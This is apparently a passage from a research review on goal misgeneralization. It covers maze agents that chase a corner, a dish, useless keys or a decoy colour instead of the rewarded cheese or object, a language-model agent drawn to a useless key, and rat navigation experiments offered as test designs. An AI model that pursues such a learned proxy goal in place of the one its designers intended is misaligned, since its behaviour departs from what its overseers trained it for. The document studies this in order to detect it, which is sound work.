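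The gridworld calculation by Langosco and colleagues, which separated an agent with a goal from one that had memorized a route, does not resolve this for trained agents, because they generated the paths themselves with simple rules. In their "memorized" path, the agent moved at random for 50 steps and followed the old route to the goal only if it happened to cross that route.

Cheese in the Corner is less open to this objection. The mouse can start on any open square, so the agent practises all over the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested it on newly generated walls. If an agent reaches the corner from nearly any start in a new maze, its behaviour is consistent with a place goal in Shah and colleagues' sense, even if the agent is following many small rules about where to turn.

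## The case for a learned object, and which of its features counts

When the reward, a piece of cheese, can be on any open square of a new maze, an agent that goes to a fixed place, or as far as possible in one direction, will find it only by luck. An agent that takes short routes to the cheese in unfamiliar mazes, wherever it lies, must be using what the cheese looks like. Such behavior is the best evidence that agents can learn to seek an object.

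The routes have to be short because an agent could also find the object by searching the whole maze. In a 5-by-5 maze in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent moving at random took 96 steps on average to reach an object, and a trained agent took 4. Some trained agents averaged only 38 steps when the objects were invisible, so they had apparently learned some way of searching, but searching alone would not get the average down to 4.

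Even then, the agent may be seeking any of several features of the object. If the reward in training is always a yellow line, an agent does equally well by seeking yellow things or by seeking lines. Colour and shape appear together in training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun, so only a test that separates them can show which one the agent uses.

### A yellow gem and a red line

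Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. Going to the gem counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

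The result is weaker than it sounds, because the agent often could not see the red line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a 25-by-25 maze, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line can disappear. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 random levels and found that the line was invisible in about half of them and the gem in about a fifth. An agent that sees only the gem isn't choosing between colour and shape. Even when both objects were visible, each covered one to four pixels, which left little shape to recognize.

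### A thousand agents in a small maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the test to remove these problems. The maze was always 5 by 5, so both shapes were visible. They redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original line and gem were slightly different yellows. They also removed dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other, and ended the episode when the agent reached either object. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

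They measured each agent's preference, the share of episodes in which it reached one object before the other, separately from its ability, the average number of steps it took. Both measures are necessary because a 50% preference is ambiguous. A skilled agent that doesn't care which object it gets would score about 50% and take about 4 steps. An agent that wanders until it bumps into something might also score about 50%, but it would take about 96 steps.

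To estimate how often an agent touches an object by accident, the experimenters paired a yellow line with an invisible object, much like the invisible coin in CoinRun. The agent crossed the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

The first 100 agents all trained on a yellow line, with the same procedure but different random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting values and generate its training mazes). Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the 2022 test. Several had no preference, although they navigated the maze just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

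The agent seems to go by shape when the line is green and by colour when it is red. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this odd pattern to how the agent receives colour. The network receives a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. If the agent relies on the green grid, a red line hardly registers, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line and a yellow gem both register, but the line also has the familiar shape, so the agent goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid would miss the green line and go to the gem.

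To test this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, where a red line does not appear in the green grid. Agents that preferred a green line to a red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the colour grid seems to explain much of the behaviour but not all. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned both the shape and a colour.

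Another result does not fit the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents on a red line against black, and in testing the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Only the red grid shows the training line, and the two test objects are equally bright in that grid, so one would expect the agents to prefer the line for its shape. The researchers say they can't explain the result.

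They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents on a white line. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Researchers who tested a single agent could easily miss such a case, or find it and assume it was typical.

### When shape counts for more than colour

Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. They trained 108 maze agents on one object, or on two different objects one after the other. They tested each agent with all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

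For each agent, they summarized the results by giving every object an Elo score, the kind used to rate chess players. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to be.

How much shape mattered depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young capture this with a model in which any two objects have a similarity s, found by adding up the similarities between their features. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on an object g, the model gives the value of another object x as

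value(x) / value(g) = s(x, g) / s(g, g).

Under the fitted similarities, an agent trained on a red cross values a blue cross at about 63% of the red cross, and a red ring at only 25%. An agent trained on a red diamond values a blue diamond at 42% of the red diamond, and a red ring at 47%. A cross apparently stands out to the network much more than a diamond.

Two differences from the Brown and Young mazes probably explain why the 2022 agents favoured colour. Each square in the Brown and Young mazes is 16 by 16 pixels, which makes shapes much easier to see. The red and blue objects in those mazes also use separate colour channels, whereas the red line and yellow gem in the 2022 mazes both use the red channel.

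Earlier training also affects which features an agent values. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue things and diamonds. An agent that had already learned to seek another red shape came to value crosses much less after training on a red cross than an agent trained only on the red cross. Seeking red already worked, so the first agent had little need to learn the new shape. These individual examples are less certain than the averages because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed.

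### Cheese on a Dish

An agent can confuse two objects that always appear together, as well as two features of one object, such as colour and shape. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in an environment called Cheese on a Dish. In most training levels, a piece of cheese and a dish share a random square. The mouse gets a reward only for the cheese, but reaching either object ends the episode. In the remaining levels the two are usually apart, so a mouse that goes to the dish misses the cheese.

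Under ordinary training, agents learned to seek the cheese if the two objects were placed separately in about 1% of levels. With fewer such levels, they often went to the dish when the objects were apart. In Cheese in the Corner, the share needed was about 10%. One possible reason is that an agent seeking a dish can already reach an object anywhere in the maze and only needs to switch objects, while an agent seeking a corner has more to learn.

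The 1% figure also depends on how the agent sees the dish. The cheese has one input grid, but the researchers gave the dish six identical grids to make the agent more likely to pursue it. When they gave the dish only one, agents were much less likely to go wrong, even if the objects were apart in very few levels. Longer training also helped somewhat. With the objects apart in 0.1% of levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps, but when the share was even lower, 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem.

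A similar problem arises when a robot learns from human corrections. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a laptop and a cup stood close together, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models could learn this from corrections to the robot's movements, but one did when the corrections involved moving the laptop away.

### Keys and Chests

Sometimes an agent learns to seek an object that was only a means to the reward. Matthew Barnett proposed a test of this in 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it as a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up keys by walking over them and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth collecting. The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless.

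The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed the reward and gained it nothing. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the picture. Those keys are only part of the display, so the agent was apparently responding to how a key looks rather than to what it could do with one.

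Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys are easier to learn about because the agent comes across them more often than it receives a reward, and in training more keys meant more open chests. Unlike the other proxies in their experiments, collecting keys did not match the intended goal perfectly in training, but it was close enough to score well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Under ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless the levels with more keys than chests made up at least about 10% of the total. The researchers point out that picking up several keys early can be sensible if it saves time later. The number of keys collected is therefore a poor measure of the proxy goal, and the length of the agent's detours would be a better one.

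### A useless key and a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a related test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model receives a maze as text, with a letter for each object, and chooses one move at a time. The prompt states the goal, which is to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, so the test is whether another object can pull the agent away from that square.

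When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The 75% figure is hard to interpret. About 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, so the figure covers only a small number of mistakes. It also has no obvious baseline. If the key is in the opposite direction from the goal, nearly every wrong move will bring the agent closer to the key, whether or not the key attracts it.

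A better-controlled test used mazes with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference between the paths would pick it up in about 50%, and a result as high as 67% would be unlikely by chance in about 100 runs. The researchers also ran the agent in identical mazes without the key, and its routes often differed. But they don't report how often it took the same path without the key, which would show whether it already favoured that side. The agent did about equally well in mirrored and rotated mazes, though this doesn't rule out a preference for one path in a particular layout.

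The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. A simpler explanation is that the prompt may have led the model to treat the key as important. The prompt describes keys and doors at length and includes a line stating that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Repeating the test without those instructions, or with a meaningless letter in place of the key, would help distinguish the two explanations.

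### Designing a decoy

A decoy should be as easy to see as the object it competes with, and experimenters need to check this in the picture the agent receives. The red line in the 2022 test looked fine at full resolution. The two objects should also be the same size, because a larger one covers more pixels and may attract the agent for that reason alone. The six grids for the dish had a similar effect, but that was deliberate.

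The two objects should also be equally far from the agent, measured along the shortest path rather than in a straight line. Otherwise an agent that takes whatever is closest will seem to prefer one of them. Neither object should block the way to the other. Random placement evens out differences in distance over many levels, but equal paths make each choice more informative.

Experimenters can best tell which features count by changing one at a time. If an agent was trained to reach a yellow line, a choice between a yellow gem and a red line shows at most whether colour or shape influences it more. It doesn't show whether the weaker feature has any influence. Experimenters can instead offer a yellow line and a red line to test for colour, then a yellow line and a yellow gem to test for shape. After that, the choice between the yellow gem and the red line is useful for seeing which feature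 the agent follows when the two conflict.

Every test also needs a control that differs only in that the decoy is missing or invisible, to show how often the agent would cross that square anyway. Experimenters should record how often the agent reaches neither object, because a strong preference between two objects means little if the agent usually ignores both. Preferences vary with the random seed, so experimenters should repeat the test on several separately trained agents.

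Even a well-designed decoy cannot show exactly what an agent recognizes. An agent that chooses yellow over red may be looking for yellow, for anything bright in the green grid, or for anything that is not red. Further decoys can rule out some of these explanations, but others will still fit. An agent that ignores a decoy may have no interest in it or may not detect it.

A decoy also can't show whether the agent seeks an object for its own sake. An agent that collects useless keys may have learned to value keys, or it may value only chests and wrongly expect to need more keys, because it always needed more in training. In either case, it would take the same detours to collect them.

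## The case for several goals, or none

An agent may learn more than one of these goals, or none, and in either case no single label of "place", "direction" or "object" would describe what it learned. If the cheese was always near the top-right corner in training, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese both led to reward, and training may have strengthened both. Such an agent could go to the cheese in one maze and to the corner in the next. Or the agent may have no goal at all, only a set of responses to situations like those it trained in.

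The best evidence for several goals comes from the agent Mini and colleagues studied, which trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

### Decision squares

These mazes have only one route between any two squares, so the routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the agent's behavior in that maze can't show which of the two it prefers.

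The researchers ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Fewer of these successes should be accidental than in CoinRun, because the cheese was never on the way to the corner.

Someone who always guesses "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. To see whether the layout of a maze allows better guesses, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

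ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Here p is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, and the x's are three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

All three weights were negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. On mazes the researchers had not used for fitting, the formula was right 82.4% of the time, cutting the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some errors are unavoidable because the agent draws its moves at random from its network's probabilities and can behave differently on two runs of the same maze.

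If the agent chose between the cheese and the corner at random, no measurement would help predict its choice. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. In some of the mazes where the agent missed the cheese, it found its way to the top-right corner, which also takes skill. This counts against the explanation that the agent seeks only the cheese but navigates poorly, though that might also produce more failures at long distances.

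### Straight-line distance

The third distance, measured in a straight line, should not affect an agent that maximizes discounted reward, because only the number of steps delays the reward. Cheese behind a wall can be two squares away in a straight line but thirty steps away along the path. Yet among mazes with the same number of steps, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was greater.

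The agent receives the whole maze in one picture, so even distant cheese is in view. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness itself draws the agent to the cheese. The network's design may contribute, because most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring parts of the picture. Cheese near the mouse can therefore affect what the network computes about the mouse's surroundings at an earlier layer than distant cheese can.

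The evidence that the straight-line distance to the cheese matters is weaker than the evidence for the other two distances. Removing the distance from cheese to corner reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing the straight-line distance reduced it only to 81.7%, and removing the number of steps to the cheese reduced it only to 81.9%. These last two measurements are closely related, so either can largely replace the other. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy.

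Mini and colleagues also fitted the formula to 13 agents trained with regions from 3 to 15 squares wide, including the original one. The weights for the number of steps and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The weight for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

The formula also assumes that each extra step changes the left-hand side by the same amount. If the real effect levels off or drops suddenly, the misfit could show up as an effect of straight-line distance, even though the agent doesn't respond to that distance.

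Changing one distance while holding the others fixed would avoid this. Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the agent became far less likely to go for it. Changing the straight-line distances without changing the path length is harder, and their attempts gave mixed results. Visual closeness probably influences this agent, but the evidence is much stronger for path length and the cheese's distance from the corner.

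### More than cheese plus corner

The agent makes detours for cheese in some mazes but not in others. In an earlier blog post, Mini and colleagues describe a maze where it went four squares out of its way to fetch the cheese before heading to the top-right corner. In another maze, it did not make a two-square detour. The cheese in the second maze was closer to the agent's route, both in steps and in a straight line, but further from the corner. It would be hard to explain the agent's behavior in both mazes with one fixed value for cheese and another for the corner.

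In the same post, the researchers say they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed mazes where the agent did something else as exceptions. They now consider that a mistake and think the agent's goals are richer than those two. They don't specify the other goals, so they are warning against the two-goal account more than proposing a replacement.

Perhaps the agent has one goal with a longer description, such as "cheese, if it is near the top right". That would fit training perfectly, because all the cheese was near the top right. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, call this the problem of granularity, meaning that it is hard to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. So whether the agent has several simple goals or one complicated goal depends partly on how we describe it.

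Behaviour over time could help to decide whether the agent has a single goal. If the agent moves towards the cheese, gets closer to it, and then turns round and heads for the corner, a single fixed goal would explain that badly, unless the turn was a random slip. Statistics that give one outcome per maze can't reveal such reversals. Edits to the network's internal activations offer some support for separate goals, since they could make the agent mostly ignore the cheese and still go to the top right.

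Having several goals doesn't make an agent erratic. The agents that Brown and Young trained on two objects in turn still valued features of the first, yet Elo scores predicted their choices fairly well. If s is an object's score, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

On this scale, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time.

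### Would a richer task produce a plain cheese-seeker?

A reader of the maze statistics objected that the mixture might appear only because the task was too easy. With the cheese always near one corner, the agent could collect it nearly every time without learning to seek it everywhere. The reader predicted that if training also put cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent would almost always find the cheese rather than divide its time between two corners and the cheese.

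One of the researchers doubted that a slight change would be enough, because even the agent trained with a 15-by-15 region sometimes went to the corner. The same researcher agreed that scattering 25 possible cheese positions over the whole maze could well produce something closer to an agent that simply seeks cheese. Neither of them reported training an agent this way.

The Cheese in the Corner experiments partly support the objection, since agents largely stopped seeking the corner once about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues still found blind spots in some agents that did well on average. So the mixture may be common only where training leaves a goal partly unsettled. The agent with the 5-by-5 region is one such case, and we can't predict its behaviour by assuming that it seeks the cheese or that it seeks the corner.

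### The detour test

An experimenter can test whether an agent has two goals by making it trade one off against the other. The agent starts at a fork, with the cheese d₁ steps along one branch and the old corner d₂ steps along the other. Reaching either ends the episode, so the agent can't reach both. The experimenter varies d₁ and d₂.

An agent that seeks only the corner will never turn towards the cheese, however close it is. An agent that seeks only the cheese will always turn towards it. An agent that values both should switch at some point. If it values the cheese at V₁ and the corner at V₂, and discounts by γ per step, it should choose the cheese when V₁γ^d₁ is greater than V₂γ^d₂, which means

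d₁ − d₂ < ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(1/γ).

With γ at 0.9 and the cheese worth twice as much as the corner, the right-hand side is about 6.6, so the agent should walk up to six steps further for the cheese. The switching point measures how much the agent values one goal relative to the other.

Two goals with fixed values would be enough to explain the agent's choices if the switching point were the same all over the maze, but the pair of mazes with the four-square and two-square detours suggests that it varies. Discounting also looks like the wrong explanation for why the agent avoids longer walks. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with γ at 0.999, so twenty extra steps reduce a reward by only 2%, and two squares should make almost no difference to an agent that had learned that discount. Distance may matter more because it indicates how closely a maze resembles the ones where the agent found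 cheese in training.

Several things can spoil the test. A long path gives an agent that moves partly at random more chances to stray, so the first move at the fork is a better measure than arrival. Moving the cheese changes its distance from the corner as well as how far the agent must travel to fetch it, so it is better to lengthen the path by moving walls instead. An agent that only seeks cheese but fails to detect it from afar would also appear to switch. Blocking the branch to the corner would help rule this out, because an agent that then fetches the distant cheese must have been able to detect it.

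### Agents and devices

The remaining possibility is that the agent has no goal. Psychologists test rats for this by making the reward unappealing and seeing whether the rats still go to it. The best-known test for software is the comparison Langosco and colleagues used to tell a goal-seeking path from a memorized one. It comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which calls a system described by its goal an "agent" and one described by a fixed rule a "device".

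They borrow the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described attributing beliefs and desires to something as a strategy for predicting it. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "if it is colder than this, start heating" are about equally simple. A network that plays Go may only react to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

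The calculation averages the path's probability over a list of possible goals, allowing for occasional mistakes, and then over a large set of fixed rules. If both kinds of explanation start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device).

In the 20-by-20 gridworld that Langosco and colleagues used, the fixed rules could depend only on the last move and the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. The table gives the results for their four kinds of scripted path. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better prediction.

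| Case | Path | −log p, pursues a square | −log p, follows a fixed rule | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Shortest route to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved; shortest route to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Start moved; random steps, unless the path meets the old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
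| Robust | Goal moved; shortest route to its new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path in the first row is more than three million times as probable if the agent is pursuing a square as it is if the agent is following a fixed rule. In the capability failure, the path is about 14 times as probable under the fixed rules. The test gives the misgeneralizing path and the robust path the same probability because both head efficiently for a square, so only the reward distinguishes them.

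### Where the test falls short

The capability failure in the table is mostly a random walk, and neither explanation predicts it well. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result, 0.08, for a system that moved at random for 100 steps. A low probability therefore doesn't establish that an agent has a habit, because the agent may just be moving at random.

A well-practised habit can be harder to recognize. Suppose an agent walks from cell 1 to cell 10 of the ten-cell corridor, with the coin removed. Under the formulas from Orseau and colleagues, the path has a probability of about 0.011 if the agent pursues one of the ten cells, and about 0.007 if it follows a fixed rule. The probability of "agent" is then only about 59%, because the simple rule "having gone right, go right again" predicts nearly the same path as a place goal. An agent with a direction goal would tend to be classified as a device,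 since the list of goals contains only cells.

An agent with several goals can also be misclassified as a device. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When they assumed a single goal throughout, fixed rules predicted the path much better than goal-seeking did. When they allowed the goal to change occasionally, the probability of "agent" rose to nearly 1. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes in their gridworld test, so it could misclassify an agent that changes goals partway.

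The fixed rules in both experiments were also very limited. A trained network receives the whole picture, and a rule with the same information could list the best move for every square and so predict a place-seeker's path perfectly. The comparison would then depend on how heavily the observer chooses to penalize long rules.

Later measures address some of these problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score for how much better a given goal predicts behaviour than chance does. A mouse choosing between two directions scores 0 if it moves at random, 0.19 if it picks the correct one 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. One could score the 5-by-5 agent separately for the cheese and the corner. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, so one has to check which way it went.

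Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that computation is another obstacle, and that Orseau and colleagues had tried their test only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to distinguish policies that are nearly optimal for some randomly chosen reward from policies chosen at random. This takes less computation, but it estimates whether a policy looks optimized for something without identifying what, so it would not help determine whether an agent seeks the cheese or the corner.

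### Lost, or after something else?

Researchers usually separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure with simpler checks. The agent should still do well in ordinary levels, be able to reach the relocated reward, and reliably end up at some other target when it misses that reward.

In the CoinRun experiments with a few moved coins, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in the training levels, but counted missed coins in the test levels. A death caused by a moved coin in a test level would therefore appear in neither count. Recording every outcome in the same levels would avoid this.

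A low score should also be compared with what the agent could have achieved. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures the skills a task requires, then estimates the score an agent would get if it used them fully. Full use counts as 1 and random behaviour as 0. Suppose a random mouse finds the cheese in 20% of mazes and a mouse making full use of the agent's navigation skill could find it in 70%. An agent that finds it in 60% scores 0.8, and its failures are mostly due to limited skill. An agent that finds it in 25% scores 0.1, so it could do much better and is probably doing something else.

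Skill is hard to measure separately from the goal. An agent that has only practised routes to the top right may be unable to navigate elsewhere, so asking it to fetch distant cheese tests both at once. The mazes where the 5-by-5 agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner are ambiguous for the same reason. Researchers could investigate them by starting the agent from many squares of the same maze. If it keeps arriving at the same unexpected square, it has probably learned some tendency to go there, but if it stops in a different place each time, it is more likely to be lost.

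## Separating place from direction by moving the arena and the start point

A rat that always finds food in the same arm of a maze may have learned where that arm is, which way to run, or only which way to turn. Psychologists have designed experiments to tell these apart since the 1940s, and most of the designs also work for software agents.

The original dispute was over whether rats in a maze learn places or turns. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that they have a place goal and learn where food is in relation to things around the maze, such as a window or a radiator. Clark Hull, whose theory was the main rival, thought that they learn habits, such as turning right at a junction, which grow stronger each time they are rewarded.

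### Starting from the opposite arm

In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues compared place learning with response learning in a plus-shaped maze. Goodman (2021) describes the design in *Place vs. Response Learning*. Each rat started from the north arm on some trials and the south arm on others, and the food was in the east or west arm. For one group, the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For the other group, the food changed arms along with the start, so the same turn always led to it.

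Rats counted as having learned the task after ten trials in a row without an error. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that all the rats in the place group reached this standard, but only three of the eight in the turn group did so within 72 trials. Tolman and colleagues concluded that rats learn places more easily than turns.

Later experimenters adapted the maze to find out what a rat had already learned. They trained the rat from one start arm with the food always in the same place, so it could reach the food either by going to that place or by repeating the same turn. Then they started it from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned the place went to the usual arm, while one that had learned the turn went to the other arm. In Packard and McGaugh's 1996 experiment, most rats went to the usual place after 28 training trials, but most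 repeated the turn after 56.

Other experiments gave different results. Rats tend to rely on places in rooms with plenty to look at, and on turns in bare surroundings. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever cues are relevant and are not by nature place learners or turn learners.

However, none of these experiments showed that the rats had learned a place. If the food is in the west arm, a rat coming from the north has to turn right and a rat coming from the south has to turn left, but both then run west. A rat that had learned only to run west would do just as well as one that had learned where the food was. Starting rats from the opposite side can therefore distinguish learning a turn from learning a place or a direction, but it can't distinguish place from direction. Moving the coin in the ten-cell corridor had the same limitation, since it distinguished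 the object from place and direction but not those two from each other.

### Shifting the maze

Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews made this criticism in 1949 and dealt with it by moving the maze. In one position, a rat started from the south and found food by turning right and running east. The experimenters then shifted the maze 122 cm to the right, so that its west arm ended about where its east arm had ended. The rat still started from the south, but now it had to turn left and run west to reach the same spot in the room.

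Blodgett and colleagues shifted and rotated the maze for other groups of rats so that only a direction or only a turn reliably led to food. The rats that could rely only on place made the most errors. They concluded that Tolman's rats could have been following a direction.

Whyte used the same idea to test trained rats in a T-shaped maze filled with water, where the reward was a hidden platform the rat could climb onto. Suppose a rat starting from the south has learned to turn right into the east arm. The table shows which arm it should choose in three tests.

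| Test | If it learned the place | If it learned the direction | If it learned the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze shifted to the right, start in the south | West | East | East |
| Maze not shifted, start in the north | East | East | West |
| Maze shifted to the right, start in the north | West | East | West |

Because the rat has only two arms to choose from, a single test can separate only one of the three possibilities from the others. Any two of these tests together can distinguish all three, because each possibility leads to a different pair of choices. Whyte gave each rat only one kind of test, though, so the comparison is between groups of rats.

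After 64 training trials, all eight rats in the shifted maze first chose the arm that matched both the direction and the turn. In the unshifted maze with the opposite start, seven of eight first chose the arm that matched both the place and the direction. Of place, direction and turn, only direction explains both results. When Whyte combined the shift with the opposite start, the rats' first choices were evenly split, but they spent more time in the arm that matched the direction.

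In another test, Whyte rotated the maze by 90 degrees so that neither arm lay in the trained direction, and all nine rats chose the trained turn over the trained place. Rats were also more likely to choose the trained turn over the trained direction early in training, after only 16 trials, than they were later.

A rat's first choice can be misleading evidence of a place goal. In the shifted maze after 16 trials, half the rats first chose the arm at the old place, but all of those rats then spent more of the 60-second test in the other arm.

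### When the animal does not notice the shift

Rats may do badly on the place task because they don't realize that the maze has moved. In *Surface Location Has Priority Over Distal and Local Cues for Place Learning*, Horne (2006) moved a plus maze 93 cm between trials but kept the food at the same spot in the room. None of the eight rats learned to find the food reliably within 300 trials.

Other rats did much better when the experimenter put two plus mazes side by side and started the rats sometimes in one and sometimes in the other. The two starting spots in the room were the same as before, but each was now in a different maze. A larger structure was not enough by itself. When rats always started from the middle of three joined mazes, and the experimenter moved all three, only one of seven rats learned the task.

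The rats could see the room in every version, so they had the information they needed. Horne suggests they used it only after noticing that they were starting from different points. A rat that goes to the wrong spot after a shift may therefore be able to learn places but not have noticed the change.

Rotating the maze makes the change more obvious than shifting it sideways. In a second experiment by Whyte, all eight rats learned the place task when the maze rotated by 90 degrees between trials, but only one of eight did when it shifted sideways. However, a rat could succeed with two rotated positions without learning a place, by learning a separate rule for each start, such as "if facing north, turn right".

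### Moving the pool

Psychologists have often used the Morris water task to study place learning. A rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. The experimenters release the rat from several points around the edge, so it can't succeed by repeating one turn. It has to use what it can see of the room, because the round wall looks the same on every side.

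Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008), in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, put a pool 1.5 m across on rollers. They trained 16 rats with the pool and the platform in fixed positions. For the tests they took the platform out and, for half the rats, moved the pool by 75 cm. The platform's old position in the room was then on the opposite side of the pool, 75 cm from its old position relative to the pool wall. They released the rats from a point equally far from both positions.

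In each of four tests, after 60, 120, 180 and 240 training trials, all eight rats in the moved pool swam first to the position that was correct relative to the pool but wrong relative to the room. The eight rats whose pool had not moved always went first to the trained position, so the rats in the moved pool were evidently not lost. Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton (2007), in *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, found that seven of eight 24-day-old rats also went first to the position that was correct relative to the pool.

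Hamilton and colleagues also tried to train rats to seek a position in the room. During training, they moved the pool between two positions but kept the platform in the same place in the room. The rats learned to swim straight to it, and in a test with the pool in one of the two familiar positions, seven of eight went there first. With the pool in a new position, only two of eight did. The other six went to a spot that matched the platform's location within the pool at one of the training positions. The rats had apparently learned where to swim separately for each pool position.

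Training rats with the pool in four positions worked better. When the pool was then moved to a new position, six of eight rats reached the correct spot in the room before a comparison spot. Rats whose platform moved with the pool still learned faster, and all eight passed the equivalent test.

### Hiding the wall

The pool wall seemed to matter, so Hamilton and colleagues raised the water until only 4 cm of the wall showed instead of 22 cm, and used clear plastic sheets to keep the rats from climbing out. They trained rats with the pool in one position and then moved it. This time, six of eight rats went first to the platform's true position in the room.

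In a follow-up study, *Evidence for a shift from place navigation to directional responding*, Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2009) found that this preference disappeared with more training. They trained three groups of eight rats for 12, 24 or 36 trials before moving the nearly full pool. Seven of the eight rats preferred the true position in the room after 12 trials, four did after 24, and none did after 36.

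The groups were small, and the preference after 12 trials was weak. None of the four measures, such as how soon the rats reached each spot, showed a statistically significant difference for the group as a whole. The change over time is clearer, because all eight rats in the last group preferred the position relative to the pool. Most rats in the middle group had clear preferences, but these went opposite ways, so a group average would have suggested that the rats were undecided.

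The two positions coincided throughout training, so the reward never favoured one over the other. More training still changed which one the rats went to. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the small visible part of the wall, or the plastic above it, may gradually have gained more influence. A software agent's preference could also shift during training, so a test is worth repeating at several points.

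### A direction, or a place in the pool?

Hamilton and colleagues call what the rats did in the moved pool "directional responding". The rats searched around a particular spot rather than swimming east until they hit the wall, so their behaviour differs from pursuing a direction goal with no end point. They also could not have found the platform during training by always swimming in one compass direction. If it lay in the eastern half of the pool, a rat released near the eastern edge had to swim back towards the middle.

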